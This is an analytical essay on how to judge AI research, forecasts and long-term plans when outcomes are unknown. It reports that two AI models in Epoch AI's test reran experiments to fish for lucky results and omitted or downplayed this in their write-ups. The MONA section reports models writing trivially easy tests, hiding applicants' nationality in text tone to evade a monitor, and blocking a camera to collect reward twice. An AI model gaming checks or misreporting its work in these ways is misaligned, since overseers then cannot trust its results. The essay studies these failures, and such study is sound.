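Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe a test by the research group Epoch AI that covers a whole project, from the idea to the write-up. In the test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a new training technique. Their methods were compared with SDPO, a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain when adjusted for its slower training, and it seems to have copied existing methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

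Both write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by luck more likely. On average, the best of ten runs of a useless method will beat a typical run by 1.54 standard deviations of the random variation. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol didn't mention its reruns in its write-up.

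Owen and Bye found this out because they could read the models' working and compare the results with a known invention. They conclude that a person would have to check all of an AI's research carefully, which reduces the benefit of delegating it. Checking would be even harder when nobody knows the answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues also relied on judges with inside knowledge. Their agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results.

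### Judgement without an answer key

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, included tasks that rely heavily on judgement in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed new tests for AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) says that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also says that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". These statements are hard to reconcile unless "useful" is a higher standard than METR's bar. They suggest that models can improve for some time before anyone wants to use their designs.

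In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The task probably used the same dataset that METR (2026) had already used in September to test Opus 5.5. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) describe this dataset in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They wanted to test reasoning about questions with no accessible right answer, such as whether utilitarianism is true. They chose to rate critiques of a position, because people can often agree that an objection is good without agreeing on the conclusion. The dataset has 951 critiques, and rating a short one takes 5 to 15 minutes.

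One of the positions is a joke proof that facts alone can establish a moral duty. Its first premise is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and its second is that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three human raters rated the strength of this objection 0, 0 and 0.1 out of 1, since the premise is only about what someone believes. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, rated it 0.9. The better objection is that the second premise contains the moral claim, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do.

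The model is clearly wrong in that example, but in general "worse than people" means that a model's ratings match the reference ratings less closely than other people's do. One person, Emery Cooper, rated almost all of the critiques, and a model with better philosophical judgement than hers would score lower wherever it disagreed with her. The dataset can therefore be used to detect poor judges, but not to identify judges better than its authors.

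### When a small trial settles the matter

Researchers could avoid much of this difficulty by running a small version of each experiment, called a pilot, instead of predicting the result. This works very well for the Kaggle ideas because each full experiment had to finish within 15 minutes, so even a perfect prediction would save at most 15 minutes per experiment.

Pilots are less decisive when effects are small. If two methods differ by one standard deviation of the random variation between runs, a researcher needs about six runs of each to have a 95% chance of picking the better one. If the difference is half as large, the researcher needs 22 of each.

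A pilot can also take a lot of time. The unpublished ideas in Wen and colleagues' test took researchers an average of 103 hours each to carry out, although they were only new ways of prompting existing models. Five experts can give their opinions on a pair of ideas in about 45 minutes. Judging is therefore more than 100 times faster than doing, but the experts' accuracy was close to chance. Trying 100 such ideas would take over 10,000 hours, so a laboratory would still have to choose which ones to try.

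Running more small experiments doesn't help if their results differ from those at full scale. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers whether much progress depends on algorithms that only emerge at larger scales, though he notes that METR's recent findings are some evidence against this. Small experiments can also fail because of poor execution. In Epoch AI's test, the newer Claude Fable 5.1 had probably learned of SDPO from its training data and tried to implement it, but abandoned it after several negative experiments. Those results were misleading, since the method had worked for its inventors.

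Choosing a direction for several years of research is a different problem, because most of a direction's value lies in later ideas that nobody has had yet. There is no complete experiment to try first at a smaller scale. Bansal and colleagues predicted the effects of single changes and left sequences of changes to future work. The result of pursuing a direction also depends more on who does the work. When Bansal and colleagues had two models implement the same 66 ideas, 58 gave nearly the same result, but some open-ended ideas left so many choices that the models were in effect running different experiments. A research direction leaves far more choices open, so if it fails, people can reasonably disagree about whether the direction or the team was at fault.

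It is also much harder to train a judge on past outcomes for research directions than for pairs of ideas, where this worked well. Nobody has results from 6,000 research directions, and each new result takes years, by which time the methods and open questions may have changed. A laboratory that commits to one direction also never learns what the alternative would have produced.

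## Judging forecasts before the questions resolve

The outcome eventually settles a clearly worded forecasting question, whereas a research direction can fail without anyone agreeing on why. Until the outcome is known, a judge who wants to check whether 30% is the right probability has to estimate it too, which repeats the forecaster's work. Judging is easier than forecasting only when the judge tests something other than the event itself, such as whether the forecasts contradict one another or how accurate the forecaster has been before.

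### Scoring a forecast against the outcome

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast f and the outcome x, where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (f − x)².

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

The Brier score rewards honest probabilities. A forecaster who believes the chance is p but reports f expects a score of

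p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = p(1 − p) + (f − p)².

Only the last term depends on the forecast, and it is zero when f equals p. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely therefore expects a penalty of 0.21 if they forecast 70%, and 0.25 if they exaggerate to 90% or hedge at 50%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. The plain distance between forecast and outcome is not proper, since the same person would expect a penalty of 0.42 for forecasting 70% and only 0.30 for claiming certainty.

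The formula also shows why one outcome reveals so little. Even a forecaster who knows that the chance is exactly 70% scores 0.21 on average, all of it due to luck. To compare two forecasters, take the difference between their scores on each question and average it over n questions. If the average difference is 0.01 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.1, the 95% margin of error shrinks to 0.01 when

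n = (1.96 × 0.1 / 0.01)² ≈ 384.

With 384 questions, a forecaster who is really better by 0.01 would pass this test only about half the time. Raising the chance to 80% takes about 785 questions. The questions must also be independent, because ten questions about one election may count for little more than one.

Many comparisons of forecasters don't establish which is better. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven AI models forecast 104 football matches, and none of the 21 pairs differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons.

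Forecasts of rare disasters are even harder to score. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it 1% and another 0.1%, their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.998. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. It separates the two forecasters better, at 4.6 and 6.9, but it also can't be computed until the outcome is known.

### Contradictions a judge can find today

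Consistency checks need no outcome. Suppose a forecaster gives event A a probability of 0.6, and gives B a probability of 0.5 if A happens. Together, these imply a probability of 0.3 that both happen. If the forecaster quotes 0.4 for both and will bet at all three prices, a bettor can make a certain profit:

- The bettor sells the forecaster a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if both A and B happen.
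- The bettor spends 30 of those cents on a ticket that pays 50 cents if A happens.
- They agree in advance that, if A happens, the bettor will stake that 50 cents on B at even odds.

If A and B don't both happen, the bettor owes nothing and keeps the remaining 10 cents. If both happen, the bettor wins $1 on B, pays $1 on the first ticket and still keeps the 10 cents.

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) applied this idea to GPT-4. They found that its forecasts could change when they paraphrased a question, and that its probabilities for an event and its opposite did not always add up to 1. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used the bettor's profit to measure how badly forecasts contradict one another. They also designed a forecaster that adjusts its answers to remove that profit.

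Removing a contradiction improves accuracy a little, whether or not the event happens. In the earlier example, a forecaster gives an event 60% and its opposite 55%. The nearest consistent pair is 52.5% and 47.5%. Switching to it lowers the sum of the two Brier scores by about 0.011, from 0.463 to 0.451 if the event happens and from 0.563 to 0.551 if it doesn't, so nearly all the error remains. Only the sum is guaranteed to improve. If the event happens, the original 60% forecast was more accurate than the revised 52.5%.

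A forecaster can also be consistent but very inaccurate. Suppose A and B both happen. A forecaster who gave A a 10% chance, B a 10% chance if A happens, and both a 1% chance passes every check, but scores 0.81 on A and 0.98 on the pair. The forecaster who lost 10 cents scores 0.16 and 0.36. Consistency checks can expose some bad forecasters, but passing them is weak evidence of skill.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) measured both the consistency and the accuracy of forecasts on real questions. They had GPT-5.1 forecast each question together with related ones, such as its opposite, and then tried several ways of reconciling the answers. A language model without special training removed every measured contradiction but made the Brier score 4% worse. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent set also removed every contradiction and improved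 the score by 2.8%. Averaging ten forecasts of the same question improved it by 6.6% but left many contradictions. An AI company that rewarded consistency alone would have preferred either of the first two methods to averaging, which was more accurate.

### Paying forecasters to match one another

Some questions never resolve, such as how many people would have died of COVID-19 in 2021 under a policy the government didn't adopt. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a method for such questions. An organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, splits them into two groups, and pays each forecaster for being close to the other group's median forecast.

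This can reward honesty when forecasters expect the other group to research the question carefully and report its best estimates, because the way to predict that group's median is then to do the same research. The method is a form of peer prediction, which scores answers against other people's answers instead of the truth. In choice-matching, another form of peer prediction, respondents pick an option and predict how others will answer. Part of each person's score depends on how well the people who picked the same option predicted the answers.

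Rewarding forecasters for matching one another can also encourage laziness. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters estimating deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all answer zero without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable, because anyone who deviates alone loses the prize. If everyone knows that at least one forecaster always works hard, only the third outcome remains stable, provided they all expect hard work to lead to the same answer.

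In one experiment, 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, less than four weeks ahead. The organisers offered one group prizes for accuracy and a second group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters (people with the best records in earlier forecasting tournaments). A control group could win prizes only by lottery. The matching group was about as accurate as the accuracy group, and both did better than the control group. Their median standardised errors were −0.52, −0.53 and −0.34 respectively, where lower is better. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

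These results may not carry over to questions that never resolve. The superforecasters on the panel, whose answers everyone else tried to match, were competing for accuracy prizes that depended on the outcomes. Nobody has that incentive when there will be no outcome. In a second study, two teams of expert forecasters converged in their estimates of how 13 policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. Since the organisers paid them to converge, their agreement adds little evidence that they were right.

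The method does not correct errors that all forecasters share. Karger and colleagues' mathematical model assumes that each forecaster's information is off by an independent random amount that averages zero, so a large group's errors cancel. If everyone's information is too low by the same amount, the group's median will be equally low, and everyone will still match it. A forecaster who notices the mistake and corrects it loses money.

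Forecasts of AI progress show that this can happen among people with excellent records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in 2022 superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of AI systems reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as they did, in July 2025. Domain experts gave it 8.6%. If the organisers had scored forecasters by squared distance from the superforecasters' 2.3%, someone who said 50% would have had a penalty of 0.23, and someone who said 2% almost none. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters and the general public also underestimated AI progress the most.

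Using AI forecasters instead would not make the errors independent. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, the seven models' probabilities had an average correlation of 0.943, so a second model adds little as a check on the first. The agreement could partly reflect accuracy, since accurate forecasters would also agree closely and the best model did about as well as the bookmakers.

### Reading the forecaster's reasons

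Critique and debate test the argument for a forecast. The clearest evidence that this can help comes from Yuan and colleagues, whose main method was to train a relatively small model to read GPT-5.1's evidence and reasoning on a group of related questions and then revise the probabilities. The Brier score improved by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138, and contradictions fell by 82–90%. When they withheld the reasoning, the score improved by only 2.7%.

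The small model improved a more capable model's forecasts, which is what oversight schemes need a weaker model to do. It learned to do this from the outcomes of earlier questions, much as the models that predict machine-learning results did, so the result doesn't show that a judge without such training could tell good reasons from bad. The small model also revised the forecasts itself, so the study didn't test whether a person can confirm a flaw that an AI points out.

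The reasons given for a forecast can also show where it came from. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, describes in *Not So Fast* a Financial Times test of an AI system on US interest-rate decisions. The AI did about as well as the market, and its explanation of one forecast included the statement that it "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A reader could learn from this, before the decision, that the forecast was not independent of the market, but not whether the market was right.

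Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams of human forecasters consistently beat individuals. Team members share information as well as criticise one another, so the trials don't isolate the benefit of criticism. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks gave argument a more explicit role. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, its 169 participants went through four stages and had incentives to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Rewarding such arguments is sensible, but measuring the gain in accuracy also requires knowing the outcomes.

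Debaters can also look for a question that resolves sooner and whose answer would change their minds. In a later project, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. They searched for questions resolving by 2030 that would shift their estimates the most. Events by 2030 can settle those questions, but people must still judge how far the answers should move the estimates for 2100.

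### Whether short-term skill carries over

A forecaster's record on short-range questions helps in judging their long-range forecasts only if both depend on the same skill. Old long-range forecasts are poor evidence. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that many were too imprecise to score and the data needed to check them may no longer exist.

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) used better data. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and other well-informed people which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change. The last questions resolved in 2022.

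Specialists were more accurate than the others on nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034 compared with 0.057. On borders, they did no better (0.097 for specialists and 0.092 for the others). Everyone's accuracy fell with time, but the error grew 2.5 times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons. Forecasts therefore lost less accuracy over 25 years on the topic where specialists did better. That is some evidence that skill can last, although with two topics it could be a coincidence.

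The sample is much smaller than it looks. Tetlock and colleagues compared the groups' nuclear forecasts over 126 combinations of country and period, but only three countries on their lists declared themselves nuclear powers: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and that the period was calm.

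A good record may also depend on a disaster not having happened yet. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave nuclear war within ten years a 5% chance on average, and the others gave it 13%. No war came, so the specialists scored better on their 10- and 25-year forecasts (0.01 against 0.06, where lower is better). If a war had begun by 2007, they would have scored worse, 0.85 against 0.73. For the next 100 years the two groups gave almost the same probability, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group had the better record wouldn't change the forecast much.

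After 38 of its tournament's 172 questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on them with their estimates of existential risk by 2100 and found almost no correlation. The record therefore favours neither the optimists nor the pessimists. The result doesn't show that short-term skill is useless for long-range questions, because nobody yet knows whose long-run estimates are right. With only 38 questions, luck also makes it hard to tell which participants were skilled.

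Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Both rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. A forecaster can therefore build a good short-term record by habitually predicting little change, but this habit becomes riskier as the horizon lengthens.

### AI forecasters and the best humans

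By late 2026, the best AI systems were about level with the best human forecasters on ordinary short-term questions. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. The bots trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a latest gap of 0.26 points, which is far too small to distinguish from luck, though the four best individual forecasters were still human.

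The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that superforecasters were still ahead. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from them. One of these systems, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction platforms.

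Good Judgment objects that the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, working largely alone and rarely updating them. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for the age of this baseline becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

Another objection is that ForecastBench gives AI systems the current market price on some questions, so they can do well by copying it. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench's 527 forecasters with those prices. None had beaten the price after correction for the number of tests, though Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A judge could use market prices to spot poor forecasts before a question resolves, but rewarding agreement with the price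 would also penalise forecasters who are more accurate than the market.

Parity on ordinary questions may not extend to those that matter most for policy. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier the institute had found AI systems significantly worse at conditional forecasts, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock-market crash. Experts he spoke to thought AI systems were still behind superforecasters on these. Working out cause and effect is harder still, because a bad economy might itself decide the election. The institute is testing such forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens. This provides a ground truth that is unavailable for real policies, but only within the game.

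### Testing on questions that have already resolved

Researchers can avoid the wait by testing an AI on hundreds of questions that have already resolved. They hide the answers, ask the AI for forecasts and score them the same day. The risk is leakage, where information from after the forecast date reaches the model. Its training data may include the outcome, or a web search may return an article updated after that date.

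Yuan and colleagues guarded against both routes by using questions released after GPT-5.1's knowledge cutoff and limiting its searches to news published before each question's release. ForecastBench avoids the problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet, which, as Epoch AI notes, rules out contamination from training data. But its forecasts can't be scored until the outcomes are known.

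The choice of questions can leak information too. A question asking whether an event will happen by December can resolve in June only if the event has already happened. A set made up only of questions resolved by June would therefore contain too many events that occurred, and a model could gain accuracy just by leaning towards "yes".

Hiding the answers from a model is close to impossible when testing long-range forecasts. A fair test of 25-year forecasts that resolve in 2026 would need a model trained only on text from 2001 or earlier. Current models are trained on later text too, and a model without it would have far less training data, so its accuracy would be weak evidence of theirs.

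## Judging long plans by their early results

Judging a plan requires forecasting what will happen if people carry it out. As with a research direction, the result of the rejected option stays unknown. If a city builds a tram line, its planners will never learn how a bus network would have done. They also have to choose decades before most of the effects arrive, and their choice changes how the city develops.

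Medical researchers use the term surrogate outcome for an early sign that stands in for the result people care about. In cancer trials, for example, they may measure whether a tumour shrinks instead of waiting to see how long patients live. But a plan can improve the surrogate and make the real outcome worse.

### Heart drugs that passed the early test

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with many premature heartbeats had an unusually high risk of sudden death. They had drugs that suppressed these beats and reasoned that the drugs would prevent deaths. In NIH's *Be Skeptical About Biomarkers and Surrogate Endpoints* (2018), the cardiologist Mike Lauer recalls that doctors wrote hundreds of thousands of prescriptions. Many thought a trial would be unethical because it seemed obvious to them that the drugs worked.

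The trial the sceptics wanted, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, began in June 1987 at 27 centres, according to a registry entry published by Veeva. The patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six premature beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. Doctors first looked for a drug that suppressed each patient's premature beats, choosing from encainide, flecainide and moricizine. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 2,309 patients had entered this phase by March 30, 1989. The drugs suppressed the premature beats in 1,727 of them (75%), and only these patients went on to the main trial, which randomly assigned them to an active drug or a placebo.

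After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on the matching placebos. The organisers stopped this part of the trial in April 1989. Journal Watch gives the final count as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) and 26 among 743 on placebo (3.5%), or about five extra deaths per 100 patients. Arrhythmia caused most of the extra deaths, killing 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo, and the researchers could not explain why.

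Moricizine did no better in a follow-up trial, which compared it with placebo and ended early because of excess deaths in the first 14 days of treatment (American College of Cardiology, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial II*, 2010).

The trial was a favorable test of the surrogate because everyone in it had responded to a drug. A judge who looked only at heart rhythms would have rated the treatment a success in every patient. The link between premature beats and death was real, but it came from comparing patients with one another. A damaged heart may both produce premature beats and be more likely to fail, in which case suppressing the beats would not repair the damage.

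Some experts had doubts before the trial. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias* (Leefmann, 2021) draws on work by Bennett Holman to describe a conference that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) organised with drug companies to settle whether trials for approving the drugs should count deaths or suppressed beats. The chairman had received support from several of the companies and, on Holman's account, blocked critical discussion of the theory. The FDA accepted suppressed beats as the measure, although some of its own members said that suppressing beats did not guarantee that the drugs helped patients. If this account is right, the companies helped choose the surrogate used to judge their own products.

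Surrogates sometimes work. Lauer notes that many drugs that lower blood pressure or cholesterol also prevent strokes and heart attacks. But *Surrogate endpoints in trials* cites evidence that trials with a surrogate as their main outcome overestimate health benefits by more than 40%. It also describes how regulators approved the diabetes drug rosiglitazone around 2000 because it lowered blood sugar. Later trials found no cardiovascular benefit and more hospital stays for heart failure.

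Even a trial that counts deaths settles the question only for patients like those in it. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors wrongly extended the arrhythmia trial's result to people with other heart conditions, for whom there was no direct evidence of harm.

### Combining several early outcomes

One early outcome may miss much of what a plan does, so economists have looked for ways to combine several. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use two sets of data. The first is an experiment that records who took part in a programme and what happened to everyone soon afterwards. The second covers other people, and records their early outcomes and the long-term outcome. The method has three steps:

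1. Use the second dataset to work out how the early outcomes predict the long-term one.
2. Apply that formula to everyone in the experiment. Each person's predicted long-term outcome is their surrogate index.
3. Subtract the average index of the people outside the programme from the average of those in it.

In the simplest version, this amounts to

predicted effect = w₁ × e₁ + w₂ × e₂ + …,

where each e is the programme's effect on one early outcome and each w is the weight from the first step. Suppose smaller classes raise maths scores by 4 points and reading scores by 2. If each maths point predicts a graduation rate 0.5 percentage points higher, and each reading point predicts 1 point more, the predicted effect on graduation is 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 1 = 4 percentage points.

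The method relies on three assumptions. The experiment must compare similar people, which random assignment ensures. Early outcomes must predict the long-term outcome equally well in both datasets, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. The third assumption, surrogacy, is that the programme affects the long-term outcome only through the early outcomes. Once we know a pupil's background and test scores, also knowing the class size should not help us predict whether the pupil will graduate. Surrogacy would fail if small classes also taught perseverance and the tests did not measure it. We can't detect such a failure from the two datasets, because neither records both class size and graduation for the same pupils.

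Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, where a randomised trial had followed 5,445 people for nine years. The programme raised the average employment rate over those years by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. The researchers hid Riverside's later results and tried to predict this figure from the first few quarters of results, using 13,725 people in three other parts of California as the second dataset.

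| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |
| 36 | 6.4 | 5.8 |

After six quarters, the index was close to the true long-term effect, while the average effect so far was almost twice as large. The programme's early gains faded, and records from the other sites helped to show how well an early job predicts employment years later.

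A judge working at the time would have had less reason for confidence. The index rose from 4.7 to 5.5 to 6.1 between the fourth and sixth quarters, and a judge could not have told from those figures that it was about to level off. With the hidden data restored, Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions directly. Surrogacy looked acceptable at six quarters, but comparability failed, so the close match may be partly luck. They also calculated that, without assuming surrogacy, the six quarters of data were compatible with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4, so even the direction of the effect depends on that assumption.

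*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports another success. Estimates made with a surrogate index after the first month were indistinguishable from the effect on actual revenue over 18 months. The method did less well in a broader test by Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023). *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* applied it to nine long-running trials in development economics and found that it underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average. They suspect that the early data missed some of the ways the programmes helped people. The bias did not seem to depend on how accurately the early outcomes predicted the later ones in the second dataset, so accurate predictions there are weak evidence that the bias is small.

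Bernard and colleagues suggest treating the index as a reasonable lower bound on a programme's true effect. That is sensible if the effects it misses are mostly good, as they may be for programmes promising enough to be given a long trial. It would not be sensible for treatments like the heart drugs, whose missing effect was fatal.

### A prediction with the wrong sign

Suppose a treatment improves an early indicator by 2 units, and past data show that each unit normally saves 1 life per 100 patients. The treatment also has a side effect that nobody measures, which kills 5 patients per 100. The index predicts

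2 × 1 = 2 lives saved per 100,

but the true effect is

2 × 1 − 5 = −3,

or 3 lives lost. A larger study would not correct the error. It would estimate the 2 units more precisely and make the judge more confident in the wrong answer. Measuring the side effect would help, but only if the past data included enough people who had suffered it to show how deadly it is.

Waiting for data on deaths may not reveal the mistake either, if everyone receives the treatment. Suppose 12 in 100 patients used to die, and better hospital care alone would have cut this to 7, but with the treatment 10 die. The drop from 12 to 10 matches the improvement the index predicted. Only a comparison with untreated patients could show that deaths would have fallen to 7 without the treatment.

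The index can mislead even when the early outcomes carry the whole effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that an unmeasured factor may influence both the early and late outcomes. For instance, people with a lot of free time may visit a website more often this week and keep using it for longer. Past data then make an extra visit seem to create more loyalty than it does, so a change that attracts more visits looks better than it is. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to cases with unmeasured factors of this kind.

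### Reversals on online platforms

Online platforms have more experience with this problem than almost anyone, since the largest run over 10,000 experiments a year and most last only weeks. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The participants largely agreed that a change which helps in the short run seldom hurts in the long run. They also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate for a long-term measure, which is the early value of that same measure. A review of 200 experiments at Netflix found that the decision at two weeks matched the decision at two months in 95% of cases.

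That figure is less impressive than it looks. Two months is a short time to count as the long run, and it includes the first two weeks. As with the NeurIPS committees, much of the agreement could also be chance. If a company launches one change in ten, two unrelated sets of decisions would match 82% of the time.

The exceptions follow a pattern in which low-quality content raises use at first but lowers it later. Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks but above the comparison group's after three months.

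Such reversals may be rare among the changes engineers propose, yet common among those with the best early results. Imagine 1,000 proposed changes, of which 20 help at first and do harm later. The early result correctly predicts whether a change will help or harm in the long run in 98% of cases. But if those 20 also have the largest early gains, a company that launches the 20 changes with the best early results will launch only harmful ones. An AI system trained to raise the early measure would search for changes like these.

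Sigerson and colleagues conclude that nothing replaces a well-run long experiment, partly because platforms need many such experiments to learn which surrogates work. Few platforms have enough of them, and a government considering a new pension system may have no comparable ones.

### Rewarding foresight instead of results

AI training usually relies on later results when it can get them. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the steps that lead to the highest total reward, so an early step gets credit for rewards that arrive much later. A system can learn to plan this way, but it can also learn a plan whose early steps make the later evaluation easier to fool.

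Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that removes this incentive. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Each step is scored on its own:

score for a step = immediate reward + approval,

where approval is an overseer's opinion of how much the step improves future prospects. Later rewards do not count towards earlier steps. The system can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways the overseer expects to work.

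The researchers, all at Google DeepMind, compared the two methods in three small settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked that the tests were correct, but not that they were thorough. Under ordinary training, the first model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, and then wrote poor code that passed them. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

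In the second setting, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. The researchers generated artificial data in which nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. Given two applications that differed only in nationality, this model described the English applicant's finances more negatively than the Welsh applicant's. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without knowing nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

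In the third experiment, a simulated agent earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole, and the task ended when a camera detected the block going in. Agents trained to look far enough ahead used one block to obstruct the camera, then pushed both blocks in and collected the reward twice. The MONA agent pushed one block in and stopped.

MONA needed no extra information in these comparisons, but it needed an overseer with adequate foresight. In the block puzzle, the researchers calculated approval from a solution they already knew was good. When they added errors to the approval, the agent had to take more of its own future rewards into account to perform well, which makes cheating more likely. Even with large errors, a middle range of lookahead still worked. But two-step tasks and a puzzle with a known solution are weak evidence about whether people can foresee the effects of a plan that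 runs for years.

Basing approval on results brings the original problem back. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the rater's opinion with the result of letting a second, fixed model make the decision. The first model soon learned to convey nationality to the second through its tone. The overseer therefore has to approve each step based on what they expect from it, without using even its early results. They can use those results when approving the next step, but not to change the score of the step that produced them.

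This means giving up outcome reward and relying on the overseer's foresight. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the drawback with a move the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Giving up outcome reward would be wasteful in Go, where the result is clear within hours, but a plan whose results arrive in 30 years offers little outcome reward to give up.

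MONA protects against systems that exploit the overseer over several steps, but not against the overseer's own mistakes. For example, an overseer in 1986 who believed in suppressing premature heartbeats would have approved each prescription. MONA also doesn't prevent a system from designing a single step to win approval it doesn't deserve. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately, and they do not recommend the method for current systems.

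### Businesses run by AI agents

Running a business is a long task whose outcome is easy to measure by counting the money at the end. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had AI models run a simulated vending machine. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrongly concluded that its orders had arrived and tried to stock the machine with goods it didn't have. It then looked for a support team that didn't exist and announced that the business was closing, all within about 18 simulated days. A judge could have caught the mistake about the orders early by checking the delivery dates.

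A plan that works, but less well than the alternatives, is harder to recognise. *AutoVend* (2026) gave five AI agents a network of vending machines, where every restocking requires a paid visit. Four of the five did worse than a simple set of rules for managing stock. The agents' own accounts alone could not have shown this. Researchers can rerun a simulation with a different plan, as in the Freeciv tests, but the owner of a real shop gets one attempt.

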